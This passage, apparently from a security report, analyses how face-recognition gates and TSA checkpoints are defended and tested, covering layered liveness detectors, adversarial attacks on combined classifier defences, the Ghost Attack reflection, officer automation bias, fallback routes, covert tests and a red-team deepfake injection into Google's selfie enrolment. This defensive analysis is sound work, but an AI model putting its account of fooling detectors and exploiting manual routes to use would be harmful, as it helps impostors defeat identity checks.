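| Hiding, type 4 | 62% | 26% |
| Hiding, type 5 | 0% | 4% |
| Hiding, type 7 | 14% | 1.7% |
| Hiding, close-up photo or replay | 6% | 15% |

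Some of these gains are large, and they did not come from rejecting more genuine users, since both columns reject 1% of them. The comparison is also demanding because the best single algorithm changes from row to row, so no one product would achieve every result in the left-hand column.

The combination did worse in two rows. One of its four algorithms, from Kakao, missed no type 5 attacks by itself, but the combination missed 4%. Simply summing the scores gives every algorithm equal weight, so three poor scores can outweigh one good one. Requiring a pass from all four would block every attack that Kakao's algorithm detects, but it would also reject more genuine users.

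For type 4 impersonation, four algorithms were hardly better than one. The drop from 13% to 10% could be partly chance, and its small size suggests that the same pictures were hard for all four. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this pattern when checks share a difficulty function.

The test makes the combination look better than it is. Ngan and colleagues chose the four algorithms because they had done well on these same attacks, and the attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody was trying to beat the combination.

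### Weak defences against an attacker who knows them all

In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the attacker knows every layer and optimises against all of them. They attacked three combined defences for image classifiers, using up to 100 test pictures from each of two standard datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photos. They measured how much an attacker had to alter a picture as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

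One defence compares the classifier's answers for the original picture, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and raises an alarm if they disagree. Its developers chose the two copies to complement each other, since reducing colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. They reported 99.74% accuracy against attackers unaware of the defence, but He et al. beat it on every picture. Compared with beating colour reduction alone, beating the combined defence took changes 23% larger on pictures of digits, but smaller changes on colour photos.

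Another defence used one general classifier and 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the ten digits. The attack made the general classifier and every relevant specialist output the same wrong digit, again for every picture. The changes to the pictures had to be 81% larger than those needed to fool a single undefended classifier, but they were still small.

The third combined three detectors that different teams had developed separately, and any one of them could raise the alarm. This is the closest of the three to a buyer adding products from several suppliers. The average change needed rose from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three, which was still too small for a person to notice. To find out why, He and colleagues designed attacks against one detector at a time and tried them on the other two:

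| Attack designed against | Also fooled Gong's detector | Also fooled Metzen's | Also fooled Feinman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | – |

Anyone who beat Gong's or Metzen's detector needed almost no extra effort to beat Feinman's too. Feinman's therefore added little protection to the other two, although its method was quite different.

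*ATHENA* (2020) is more optimistic about weak defences, arguing that they can complement each other if there are enough of them and they are diverse enough. Its method trains many classifiers, each on a differently transformed copy of the data, and combines their answers, for instance by majority vote. The paper notes that two or three transformations rarely work against every kind of attacker, which is consistent with He and colleagues' view of small combinations. Using many classifiers isn't enough by itself either, since the digit defence failed with 21.

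The 2017 result does not carry over directly to a gate. The attackers had full access to every model and altered digital files, whereas a pattern on a pair of glasses has to survive printing, lighting and movement. The result does explain why the NIST figures do not measure protection against an adaptive attacker. Adding scores helped against attacks that already existed, but someone who could study the combined score could optimise against it much as they would against a single model.

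### One reflection, three models

Fitzsimmons and Czajka claim that the Ghost Attack, their reflection of the target's face in a sheet of glass, defeats the matcher, PAD and morph detection simultaneously, which would make it a textbook common-cause failure. They recorded videos for 100 identities and tested each layer:

| Layer | Models tested | Frames that passed |
|---|---|---|
| PAD, with a strong reflection | 3 | 80% to 96% |
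| Morph detection, set to reject 3% of genuine pictures | 4 | 16% to 61% |
| Matcher at an FMR of 1%, accepted as the target | 5 | 0% to 7.3% |
| Matcher at an FMR of 5%, accepted as the target | 5 | 0.5% to 9.3% |

The paper's headline rate for the matcher is higher, at 32.75% for ArcFace with a false match rate (FMR) of 5%. But most of those frames matched someone other than the attacker or the target, which would not open a door for someone claiming to be the target. More worryingly, the matcher buffalo_l, at an FMR of 1%, accepted at least one frame as the target in 27 of the 100 videos. One such frame would be enough to pass the matcher at a gate that keeps trying new frames until one matches.

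The experiment shows that each layer is vulnerable to the reflection, but the paper gives no rate for passing all three layers at once. With the models most favourable to the attacker and an FMR of 1%, independent layers would let through 0.073 × 0.96 × 0.61, or about 4.3% of frames. If the layers are not independent, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 7.3%.

There is some sign that getting past one layer makes it harder to get past the other. An attacker needs a strong enough reflection to match the target, but two of the PAD models accepted fewer frames with the strongest reflection (80% and 89%) than with none (90% and 95%). The third model's rate hardly changed.

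The larger difficulty is that the researchers used photographs on a laptop screen instead of live attackers, and the PAD models usually accepted these photographs even without the glass. Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that using real people would not change their conclusions, but they did not test this. All five matchers were open models, and the researchers trained two of the three PAD models and all four morph detectors themselves. They tested no depth-sensing hardware. The strongest lesson is that all three layers judged the same colour picture from the same camera, so a trick that changed the light on its way to the lens altered the input to all of them.

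### Which differences have evidence behind them

The most direct evidence is for using different suppliers. NIST's combinations of algorithms beat the best single algorithm on most types of attack, with the same inconvenience to genuine users. But the results for type 4 impersonation and for the AI-written programs show that the gain is far smaller than it would be if the layers failed independently. Nobody has shown that the gain holds against an attacker who optimises against the combination.

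Different training data probably accounts for part of that gain, but NIST did not separate its effect from that of the algorithms. In the nylon mask study, one detector's error rate varied greatly with the datasets used to train it, so two versions trained on different data might well miss different masks and catch more together. The study did not measure how often such versions missed the same masks.

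Defences that process the same picture in several ways have the weakest record. Colour reduction and smoothing were combined to complement each other, but an attacker who took both into account defeated the combination.

The argument for an extra layer is strongest when that layer is a second sensor measuring a different physical property. A printed photo can closely match a face's colours but is still flat, so a depth camera should easily detect a fake that a colour camera might miss. This tailored diversity forces an attacker to satisfy two sets of physical conditions with one object. But neither NIST's test nor the Ghost Attack included depth or infrared hardware, so neither measured how much such a sensor would reduce joint misses. A second type of sensor also gives no protection against false data inserted after the sensor stage. CyberArk's fake USB camera defeated an infrared check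 by sending it a suitable picture, and an attacker who controls the computer can supply false depth data as well.

A control that uses no AI, such as a badge or a cryptographic key, adds protection because the attacker has to obtain something as well as fool the models. Even if a pattern on his glasses fools every model, he still needs the key. Failures of the two layers can still be correlated, because a thief who steals a bag may get both the badge and a photo of its owner, and a bribed employee can supply both a face and a key. An operator can estimate this overlap by asking who holds what, which is much easier than finding out which inputs fool two neural networks at once.

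## Which controls outside the model limit the damage when it is fooled?

Suppose a man whom the US government has barred from flying steals a lookalike's driving licence and buys a ticket in that name. At the airport, a camera compares his face with the photo on the licence. If he fools the face-matching system, how far he gets depends on the document check, the officer, the watch lists and the baggage scanner.

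The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) makes this comparison with its CAT-2 machines (Credential Authentication Technology 2). Each machine checks the identity document, retrieves the traveller's flight and vetting status, and compares a live photo with the one on the document, according to Biometric Update's *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access*. The TSA had these machines at more than 250 airports by April 2025, according to *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by the Transportation Security Administration* (2025), a staff report from the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

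### One stolen identity at the checkpoint

| Control | What it can stop | The man with the stolen licence |
|---|---|---|
| Document authentication | Forged or altered documents | Passes, because the licence is genuine |
| Face match | Most people who are not the person in the photo | Probably fails, unless he has a good spoof |
| Officer | Visible spoofs and poor likenesses | May pass if the likeness is good |
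| Vetting status | A listed person travelling under his own name | Passes, because the machine looks up the victim |
| Physical screening | Weapons and explosives, whoever carries them | Passes if he carries neither |

Vetting depends on the layers before it, so one false identity can defeat it and also weaken the physical screening that follows. TSA compares passengers' details with watch lists before the flight. If the checkpoint then accepts an impostor as his victim, he benefits from the victim's clean record. He may also get lighter physical screening if the victim belongs to PreCheck, TSA's programme for vetted travellers.

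The first two layers also use the same machine, the CAT-2. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the company Idemia makes both the machine and its matching algorithm. A fault in the machine, or an intruder in its software, could affect the document check, the face match and the vetting status on the officer's screen.

Physical screening is the layer that depends least on identity, since a scanner checks for a gun regardless of who is carrying it. It limits what an impostor can bring on board, although covert tests have found serious weaknesses in it, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. But only the face match and the officer at the checkpoint can stop someone who just wants to travel under another name.

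### Does the officer catch what the machine misses?

Matching an unfamiliar face to a photo is hard, even for passport officers. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked passport-issuing officers to compare photos with live people carrying ID cards. The officers accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photos. They did no better than students in a second test, or than the general population in a third. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to experience or training, so White and colleagues suggest selecting staff for their face-matching ability.

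Based on the median system in the 2025 rally, a matcher set to a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 might accept 11 in 10,000 impostors who resemble the victim. The passport officers' error rate was nearly 130 times as high. The two figures come from different tests, so the ratio is only approximate, but officers are clearly worse than the matcher at detecting lookalikes.

The officer is better than the model at catching many spoofs. He can see that a traveller is holding a tablet in front of his face, or that the man in the patterned glasses is not the man on the licence. The officer and the model therefore tend to miss different attacks, provided the officer makes his own judgement.

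In practice, the human reviewer may see the machine's answer first. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were, with and without a label giving an earlier decision on whether the pair matched. Howard and colleagues found that the labels changed how much similarity volunteers required before calling a pair a match, which moved their ratings by a full step on the response scale. The labels did not make volunteers less attentive or worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones.

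An officer's decisions can be modelled like a matcher's, with two overlapping bell curves and a threshold. An officer who accepts 14% of impostors has a threshold 1.08 standard deviations above the average impostor. If seeing the word "match" on his screen lowered that threshold by half a standard deviation, he would accept about 28%. The half standard deviation is an invented figure, because a step on a rating scale doesn't convert directly into standard deviations. But the direction of the shift matters, because it makes the officer more lenient in the cases where the matcher has been fooled.

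People may rely more on the algorithm when faces are hard to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found this for faces partly covered by masks, in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*. An impostor who hides part of his face may therefore make the officer a less useful check on the algorithm.

People who make the final decision with help from an accurate algorithm can be less accurate than the algorithm alone. Carragher and Hancock (2022, *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*) found that advice from a simulated face recognition system improved people's accuracy but never brought it up to the level of the system alone. Participants often failed to correct the system's errors, even when it erred only on pairs that people find easy, and they overruled many of its correct decisions.

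An operator who rarely overrules correct decisions can still introduce more errors than they fix. If a system is right 99% of the time, and its operator corrects half its errors but overrules 3% of its correct decisions, the combined accuracy falls to about 96.5%.

Phillips and colleagues (2018) reached a more encouraging result with forensic face examiners, the specialists who testify in court. The best algorithms were about as good as the best examiners, and combining the two gave the best results, according to Intagliata's *Computers Go Head-to-Head with Humans on Face Recognition*. This is compatible with Carragher and Hancock's findings because the studies combined human and algorithmic judgements differently. In the 2018 study, people and algorithms judged the faces separately and the researchers then combined their scores, whereas Carragher and Hancock's participants saw the system's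 answer and made the final decision. The 2018 participants were also specialists with time to examine each pair, unlike an officer at a busy checkpoint.

People also tend to miss things they seldom encounter, and an officer may check thousands of honest travellers before meeting an impostor. Mueller (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, found that automated help is useful in this situation. The evidence therefore favours keeping the algorithm but having officers record their own judgement before they see its result, at least for a random sample of travellers if doing this for everyone would take too long.

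### Keys, attempt limits and turnstiles

A second factor requires the attacker to have something besides the right face. A badge that always transmits the same number is a weak second factor, because an attacker can copy it. A better badge has a chip that uses a secret key to sign a new random number each time, so a recording of an old exchange is useless.

If a door requires an employee's badge as well as a face match, a perfect mask alone will not open it. A thief who steals the badge and makes a mask of its owner can still enter until the owner reports the theft, but also requiring a PIN makes this harder. Neither the badge nor the PIN stops an employee who has agreed to help an intruder.

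At the airport, the licence serves as the second factor, but a licence without a chip holds no secret key, so the machine can only check whether its visible features look genuine. A passport chip contains a photo with the issuing state's digital signature. A reader that checks the signature will detect a substituted photo, but not a stolen passport or a morphed photo that the applicant submitted before the state signed it.

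Some programmes do not normally check a physical document. PreCheck Touchless ID compares a live photo with passport information the traveller has already put on file. Biometric Update's *TSA Touchless ID biometric entry lanes coming to 50 additional US airports* reports plans to expand it from 15 airports to 65, with checks taking ten seconds or less. Travellers need a special mark on their mobile boarding pass and must carry a physical ID as backup, according to SlashGear's *TSA Is Expanding PreCheck System To Make The Process Smoother*. An impostor with the victim's boarding pass and a good spoof would not need to steal the victim's physical ID unless an officer asked for it, so the backup ID check is probably more secure than the face comparison alone.

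Limiting attempts makes an attacker less likely to succeed by trying repeatedly. If presentation attack detection (PAD) misses 1.7% of attacks, cutting an attacker's independent attempts from ten to three lowers his chance of getting past it from 16% to 5%. A limit doesn't stop someone who succeeds on the first attempt, and its value depends on what the system counts. The man arrested in Murcia allegedly made 38 attempts in more than 30 names, so a limit of three per name might never have stopped him. A limit per device or network address would have been more likely to stop him, although an attacker can change those too.

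Strict limits on attempts also let an attacker lock out another user by failing repeatedly in that user's name. Sending the user to a staffed desk after the last attempt avoids this, but the staff then have to be hard to fool.

A turnstile that admits one person at a time guards against a simpler attack, in which an intruder follows an employee through a door she has opened. A booth with two doors, where the second opens only after the first has closed, is stricter. Software can also require a badge to be scanned out before it can be used to enter again, so an employee cannot pass her badge back for a friend to use. These controls do not stop an impostor whom the matcher has accepted, and a turnstile does not help if somebody opens a side door, as a classmate did for the gunman at the Dallas school.

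An attendant at the lane is close enough to notice a mask, a coil held against the camera or two people squeezing through together. This control does not address lookalikes or bribed attendants.

Separate zones limit how much an intruder gains. An intruder who reaches an airport's departure lounge with a stolen licence still needs a valid boarding pass to get on a plane and a worker's badge to open the doors to the aircraft parking area. Zones work best when they use different checks. If every door in a building uses the same matcher, a spoof that opens the first will probably open the rest. Zones also give little protection against an employee whose permissions are too broad or an intruder whose target is in the first zone.

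### Finding the intruder and revoking access

A log can record which identity was used to enter, where and when, and whether a person overruled the machine. It cannot stop an intruder, but investigators can use it to trace a successful spoof and find the other doors it opened. An attacker who can edit the log can hide the entry, so the log needs protection even from the administrators of the system it records.

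Software can also search the log for patterns that no single check would reveal, such as a badge used in two distant cities within an hour, or one face under several names. A search for similar faces across new accounts might have exposed the Dutch bank fraudster sooner, because he had blended his own face into some of his selfies. These alarms don't prevent the first successful entry, and an intruder who imitates the victim's normal habits may not trigger one. As with weapon detectors, most alarms will be false when attacks are rare.

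During normal airport screening, the machine overwrites a traveller's information when the next one arrives or the officer logs off, according to a 2020 privacy assessment cited by Biometric Update. This protects millions of people from having their pictures stored or stolen, but if an airline later discovers that someone travelled under a stolen name, TSA may have no checkpoint photo of that person. TSA could still keep counts of mismatches and overrides without keeping photos. Kimery writes that the inspector general also found a problem with TSA's ability to show how effective its identity checks are.

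Once somebody discovers a theft, the operator has to revoke access. It can replace a badge or key but not a copied face, so it has to suspend the permissions attached to that face or require a second factor as well. For the stolen licence, revocation helps only if the owner reports the loss and the checkpoint has access to the report.

Delays in closing accounts can leave old permissions open for a long time. Auditors sampled 362 of the 6,179 employees who left TSA in fiscal 2024 and found that the agency did not consistently disable their computer accounts within three days, according to ExecutiveGov. TSA relied mostly on an automatic control that closes accounts after a period without logins, which would not stop an intruder who keeps logging in. In July 2026 TSA introduced a process in which personnel staff report departures and requests to close the accounts go automatically to the team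 responsible.

The operator also needs to learn that there is a reason to revoke access. Some airport workers were not enrolled in the FBI's continuous monitoring of criminal records, according to Biometric Update, so TSA might not have learned of a new offence. Some door controllers keep a local copy of the access list so that they can work without the network, and a revoked badge may still open those doors until that copy is next updated.

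### The easiest way round the camera

Every biometric system needs a fallback for people it cannot recognise. Attackers can use the fallback too, so their chance of success is that of the easiest route they can reach. If the camera route accepts 0.1% of impostors and the manual route accepts 14%, an impostor who asks for the manual route has a 14% chance of being accepted. This is true even if 99% of travellers use the camera, which would bring the average across all travellers down to about 0.2%.

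A traveller can opt out of the face scan at a US checkpoint. The officer still asks for identification and a boarding pass, as Engadget's *You don't have to let TSA scan your face* explains. The man with the stolen licence could therefore avoid the matcher and rely on his resemblance to the photo. Asking to opt out might draw the officer's attention, but many honest people opt out for privacy, so the request alone is poor evidence of fraud.

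He could also choose an airport that does not yet have the matcher. TSA plans to use CAT-2 at more than 400 airports, but in April 2025 a large share of them still lacked it. Biometric Update reports that a $41 million budget request for 2027 would move full operation up from fiscal 2042 to 2029. Until then, the network's security depends partly on the airports without the matcher, because a passenger who starts at one of them may connect at a larger airport without another identity check.

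Manual override has a similar effect on travellers who do use the camera. Eric Hysen, the former chief AI officer of the Department of Homeland Security, said that face matching for ID checks at airports and ports of entry worked more than 99% of the time, according to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). At a checkpoint with 10,000 travellers a day, a 1% failure rate would give officers 100 cases a day to resolve. If one impostor a month tried to get through, officers would see about 3,000 failed matches from innocent travellers for each attempt by an impostor.

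If an officer can overrule the matcher after a quick look at the licence, a lookalike whom it rejects still has nearly the same 14% chance of being accepted as with no matcher. Automation bias helps here, because a "mismatch" warning should make the officer stricter. If it raised his threshold by half a standard deviation, he would accept about 6% of these lookalikes. But after 3,000 false mismatches, he may learn to disregard the warning.

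The two kinds of override should therefore have different rules. An officer who doubts a match should be free to stop the traveller, since a mistake causes only a delay. Overruling a mismatch lets someone in, so it should require further evidence, such as another document or the judgement of a second officer who has not heard the first one's opinion.

Remote services have the same weakness in account recovery. A bank may protect sign-in with a face check and a key stored on the customer's phone, then let anyone who knows her date of birth register a new phone through the call centre. The police allegations in Gujarat concern changes to phone numbers linked to identity records, and whoever controls such a number may receive the codes that other services send to it. Recovery should require at least as much proof as sign-in. A bank can also delay the change for a few days and notify the customer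 through her old contact details, so that she has time to object if she didn't request it.

### Fire exits and vaults

When power, the network or the matcher fails, a door either fails open and lets everyone through or fails closed and lets nobody through.

A fire exit has to fail open for people leaving, because a locked door can kill them. A thief might therefore cut the power or set off the fire alarm to unlock it. An audible alarm, a camera and a guard who goes to the door limit this risk without trapping anyone. A vault should fail closed, because a delay in reaching the money does much less harm than losing it. It still needs a way for someone trapped inside to get out or call for help.

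Many doors can stay locked from the outside during a power cut and still let people out, because an electric lock can secure the outside handle while a mechanical handle on the inside still works. The choice is harder for doors that people urgently need to enter, such as the entrance to a hospital ward. There, a physical key held by a named member of staff may be safer than setting the door to lock or unlock automatically when the power fails.

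If an airport checkpoint's system failed open, it would admit people without an identity check, and if it failed closed, it would strand thousands of passengers. Neither is acceptable for long, so the practical fallback is for officers to check documents and faces by eye, with the error rates of human matching. An outage that lasts 1% of the year barely changes the average error rate, but an attacker may wait for an outage or cause one. During an outage, the operator can reduce the risk by opening fewer lanes, staffing them with its best face matchers and requiring a second document from some travellers.

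### Keeping a route without biometrics

Face-matching systems still need a manual route, because injuries, ageing and poor lighting make the software reject genuine people, and some people do not want a government or employer to scan their face. Stolen templates or a newly discovered spoof may also force an operator to switch off the matcher at short notice. Staff who have not checked a document by hand for years would then have to relearn the job while the matcher is off.

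A route also has to be usable in practice. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Comply to Fly?* (2025) draws on scorecards that travellers submitted about TSA's face scans. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA’s Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), 99% of these travellers received no verbal notice of their right to opt out, and half did not report seeing a sign. Engadget adds that 67% reported negative treatment after opting out, including verbal abuse and public shaming.

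These percentages probably don't represent all travellers. The League, which campaigns against the technology, recruited participants partly through social media and told them about the right to opt out. People with a bad experience had more reason to respond. Still, the accounts show that the alternative was hard to find or unpleasant to use for some travellers.

This kind of hostility adds no security, because it discourages honest people with ordinary objections, while a man travelling on a stolen licence has a strong reason to put up with it. A secure alternative would check identity another way, for example with a chip document and a PIN, or a call to the agency that issued the licence. This would take longer than a face scan, so the operator would need enough staff to keep officers from waving people through when the queue grows.

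## What do penetration tests and covert tests reveal?

Rules for overrides and fallback routes protect a checkpoint only if staff follow them even when the queue is long. An operator can find out whether staff do so, and whether the machines work as promised, by authorising someone to attack the system. The kind of attack determines what the operator learns.

### Four kinds of test

| Exercise | Scope | Rules | Output |
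|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Known flaws in a list of computers, such as door terminals with outdated software | An automated tool looks for the flaws, usually without exploiting them | A list of possible flaws, some of them false alarms |
| Penetration test | An agreed system, such as a face gate and its server | Testers try to break in within a fixed time, and the technical staff usually know | Ways in that the testers have shown to work, with proposed fixes |
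| Red-team exercise | A goal, such as reaching the server room | Testers may combine any permitted methods, and only a few managers know | The path they took, and whether anyone noticed |
| Covert test | A working checkpoint and its staff | Testers repeat a defined attempt without the staff knowing | A success rate under ordinary working conditions |

A vulnerability scan checks only for known software flaws, so it won't reveal that a gate's camera accepts silicone masks. A penetration test can reveal this, but if the testers work on the gate after hours, they won't learn whether a guard would have stopped a masked man in the lobby. A red team that reaches the server room by following an employee through a door may never have tested the face-matching software. A covert test includes the guard, but the success rate alone doesn't explain why the guard let someone through.

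People use these names loosely. Roth (2015), then inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), told the US Senate about "covert penetration tests" in which his auditors tried to get simulated threats past airport screening. News reports often call these red-team tests, but by the definitions above they are covert tests.

### Planning a test

Before testing a face recognition gate, testers have to agree with the operator on what kind of attacker they will imitate. A thief with a stolen badge and a photo from social media poses a different threat from a group that can buy the same model of gate and study it for three months. The agreement should state how much time, money, equipment, skill and inside knowledge the testers may use.

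The plan should cover all four routes: the sensor, the data feed, the model and the surrounding computers. Testing them takes different skills, since someone who makes good masks may know nothing about door controllers. The testers also need time to combine routes. Official reviews can omit such combined tests. Wilkinson reports that the September 2026 audit of computer accounts at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) examined protocols, documentation and management. A separate audit that month reported on covert tests of TSA's identity checks. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that either audit tested what an attacker could do with both a stolen account and a false identity.

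Testers should also ask for the manual route, claim to have forgotten a badge and ring the help desk. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2009) examined the exemption from standard passenger screening for armed police officers at US airports. In unannounced tests, its testers presented fake police credentials.

The timing of a test also affects what it reveals. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) points out that attackers look for periods of stress, such as bad weather, breakdowns and staffing problems. A test on a quiet day with every machine working could therefore miss the conditions an attacker would wait for.

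To protect themselves and the public, testers should carry harmless objects and written authorisation, use test accounts instead of real people's templates, and have a contact who can stop the exercise. According to the inspector general, TSA's protocols require testers to notify the appropriate people, but not TSA managers or supervisors, immediately before a covert test, for the testers' safety. The inspector general thought that only the airport police and the senior TSA official at the airport should know in advance. Nextgov's *TSA needs to improve undercover aviation security tests, GAO says* (2008) reports that in checked-baggage tests, TSA inspectors identified themselves as soon as an officer missed a test item, so that the bag never reached an aircraft.

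For every attempt, the operator should log the presentation attack detection (PAD) score, the matcher's score and the officer's decision. Reviewers can then see which layer failed or stopped the tester. Each weakness needs a named person to fix it and a deadline. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed TSA's covert tests in its 2019 report *Aviation Security*. It found that TSA had set no time frames for the process of addressing the vulnerabilities TSA identified.

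A retest should include variations on the original attack, because a vendor can retrain PAD to recognise the mask the testers used, and the gate may still accept a slightly different one.

### Sixty-seven attempts out of seventy

In the best-known covert test result, leaked in 2015, undercover testers got potential weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News, which cited officials briefed on the results. If the attempts were independent, the testers' true success rate was probably between 88% and 99%. The uncertainty is greater than that range suggests, because testers at the same airport face the same staff and machines.

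The inspector general has not confirmed the figure in public. In his November testimony, *TSA* (2015), Roth called the results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent across eight airports of different sizes, some with private screeners. CBS News later reported 15 airports in *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report*. Roth's count is safer because his office ran the tests.

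Roth also told Congress that the testers were auditors without special knowledge or training, so, as *How Not to Red Team* from the think tank CFR notes, they were not especially skilled red teamers. This makes the result worse for TSA, because a trained smuggler would presumably have done at least as well.

Two years later, inspectors tested the checkpoints again. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cites a source who said that screeners, equipment or procedures had failed more than half the time. Asked whether the failure rate was 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." A fall from 96% to about 80% would be an improvement if the tests were equally difficult, but the public cannot check whether they were. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2019) still described the problems revealed by covert testing as "persistent and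 troubling". By then it had run four rounds of tests since 2014, covering checked baggage, passenger checkpoints and the controls on access to secure areas.

The airport tests most relevant to AI came later. An audit published in September 2026 included covert tests of how well TSA's technology, procedures and staff detected fraudulent identification at checkpoints, according to Biometric Update. The tests also examined how officers responded to the systems' results, which could reveal automation bias. The test results are not public, so readers cannot use them to judge whether officers catch impostors that the matcher accepts.

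The audit probably began around February 2025, when Bielby (2025) reported in *US Inspector General to audit TSA's use of facial recognition technology* that the inspector general was starting to review the subject. If so, it took about 19 months, during which software updates could have changed the system that the auditors tested.

### People, procedures or machines?

The DHS Office of Inspector General (2017) found weaknesses in all three at passenger checkpoints and made eight recommendations. Its public summary does not specify how much each contributed to the failures. Individual cases show more clearly how the failures differ.

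ABC News reported that in one of the 2015 attempts, a metal detector sounded an alarm, but the officer who then searched the tester by hand missed a fake explosive. Better detection software would not have helped, because the alarm had already sounded. Roth had told the Senate that officers spend long hours on tedious tasks requiring constant vigilance, and that complacency could be a serious problem.

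In July 2025 DHS stopped requiring most travellers to take their shoes off, citing better technology. A classified audit later found that TSA's scanners could not screen shoes effectively, according to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its 'shoes-on' policy* (2026). If that is right, taking shoes off had compensated for a limitation of the scanners, and ending the requirement removed that protection even if the scanners worked as well as before.

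Covert-test statistics can leave out machine failures. According to Nextgov's account of the 2008 GAO report, TSA treated a checked-baggage test as invalid if faulty screening equipment caused the miss, and did not record the reasons. Suppose that in 100 tests, screening catches 40 items, officers miss 30 and faulty machines miss 30. The failure rate is 60%. Excluding the machine faults lowers it to 30 in 70, or 43%, and leaves only the officers' errors in the results.

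TSA's reason for this practice was that a badly designed test item might not resemble a real threat, in which case a working scanner should not flag it. Testers could check for this by first running the item through a scanner known to be working properly. GAO (2008) recommended that TSA document the causes of test failures, and TSA agreed. Yet Roth testified that in 2014 his office found TSA still had no process for identifying the cause of equipment-based failures in checked-baggage screening. Nor could TSA independently check whether its deployed explosive detectors were working to the correct standard. Screening had not improved since 2009, despite more than $550 million in investment.

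TSA has said that its own covert tests look for weaknesses in the system and are "not a test of how good our officers are" (TSA's *Report Encourages Process Improvements, Validates Testing Methodology*, 2008). This aim is sensible, but achieving it requires knowing when the equipment was at fault.

### A warning with the tester's description

Staff who know about a covert test will probably be more alert than usual. In April 2006 the inspector general's auditors began testing access controls at 14 US airports. On the day they finished at the third airport, TSA's operations office sent an e-mail to about 388 users of an internal message system. The e-mail described the auditors' methods and what one auditor looked like.

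A senior official recalled the message within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had read it. At least four recipients worked at three of the 11 airports still to be tested. Nobody at TSA told the auditors about the message, so they had no chance to change their methods or send different people.

TSA denied that the e-mail had compromised the tests. It said airport police had spread the warning first and that the duty officer who forwarded it had not meant to tip anyone off. The manager who handled the message said he had thought outsiders might be running unauthorised tests. The DHS Office of Inspector General rejected the manager's explanation, noting that TSA had not alerted the police or the FBI to any such threat and that the e-mail mentioned government testing.

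The published evidence does not show that the advance warning changed the outcome at any airport, but if it had an effect, it probably made security look better than it was. The inspector general added that advance warning makes results useless for comparing airports, since some staff have been warned and others have not. A test plan should therefore give anyone who hears about the test a number to call. Whoever answers can confirm that the test is authorised, and the testers learn that it is no longer secret.

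### Two synthetic faces in Google's selfie check

In July 2026 Google began letting users sign in or recover an account with a short selfie video (Android Authority, *Google wants your face to be your backup password*, 2026). To enrol, the user makes a few simple head movements in front of a camera. Google later compares a new video with the saved one.

The security company Reality Defender tested enrolment in Google's biometric account protection on an account it owned. A team member followed Google's instructions live while face-swapping software replaced their face with another person's, and the altered video went to Google as camera input, which made this an injection attack. Biometric Update's *Reality Defender red team enrolls fake faces in Google's biometric account protection* reports that both of the tester's attempts succeeded. The team used commercially available software and built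 no custom deepfake model.

The result shows that at least one combination of browser, computer and software got a synthetic face past Google's enrolment check, but two successes are too few to estimate reliably how often the attack works. Even if only 22% of such attempts succeeded, two in a row would happen about one time in 20.

The test covered only enrolment, although Biometric Update's opening sentence says that liveness checks do not effectively protect enrolment, sign-in and recovery. The researchers did not break into another person's account, which would have required a face that matched the owner's saved video. Google says in *Introducing selfie for sign-in* that it also looks for suspicious sign-in attempts, and the researchers did not claim to have beaten every such check.

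According to Google's *Take, manage & use a selfie video*, a user who is locked out or in the middle of recovering an account cannot add a selfie video, so an outsider could not get in just by enrolling a false face. The more realistic danger is that someone with temporary access adds a face to get back in later. Using a synthetic face would also let that person avoid leaving a picture of their own.

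Reality Defender sells deepfake detection, as Biometric Update's *Reality Defender brings web-based deepfake protection to enterprise* describes, and says that its red-team findings feed into its products. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful about what the company chose to test and publish, though not to doubt the two enrolments, which Google can check. A vendor has little to gain from announcing that its red team failed to beat a selfie check, so published results will tend to make such checks look weaker than they are.

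### Who should see the findings?

Roth thought TSA was justified in classifying the results of his office's tests, which smugglers could use as a guide. Secrecy is harder to justify for a remote selfie check, because attackers can test it themselves from home.

The people who have to fix a weakness still need to know about it. According to Roth, the homeland security secretary summoned TSA's leaders within 24 hours of receiving the preliminary results in 2015 and ordered a plan. His account suggests the department might have acted without the leak, though CBS News links that year's reforms to it.

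According to a March 2026 CBS News report based largely on the inspector general's letters, the department classified a key finding of the audit that covered the shoe policy as top secret. It restricted access to 13 people: seven of its own employees, three members of Congress, two of the inspector general's staff and one White House employee. TSA's leadership was not among them. The inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, issued the final report on 1 November 2025. TSA had 90 days to say formally whether it agreed with the findings, but it had not done so nearly five months later.

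Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had told lawmakers that all the recommendations had been implemented, but Cuffari wrote that he had received no evidence of this. According to Senator Chuck Grassley, GAO could not obtain the report for its own review either. The department says it is confident in its layers of security. Its general counsel warned Cuffari that his complaints to Congress about access could amount to bad faith.

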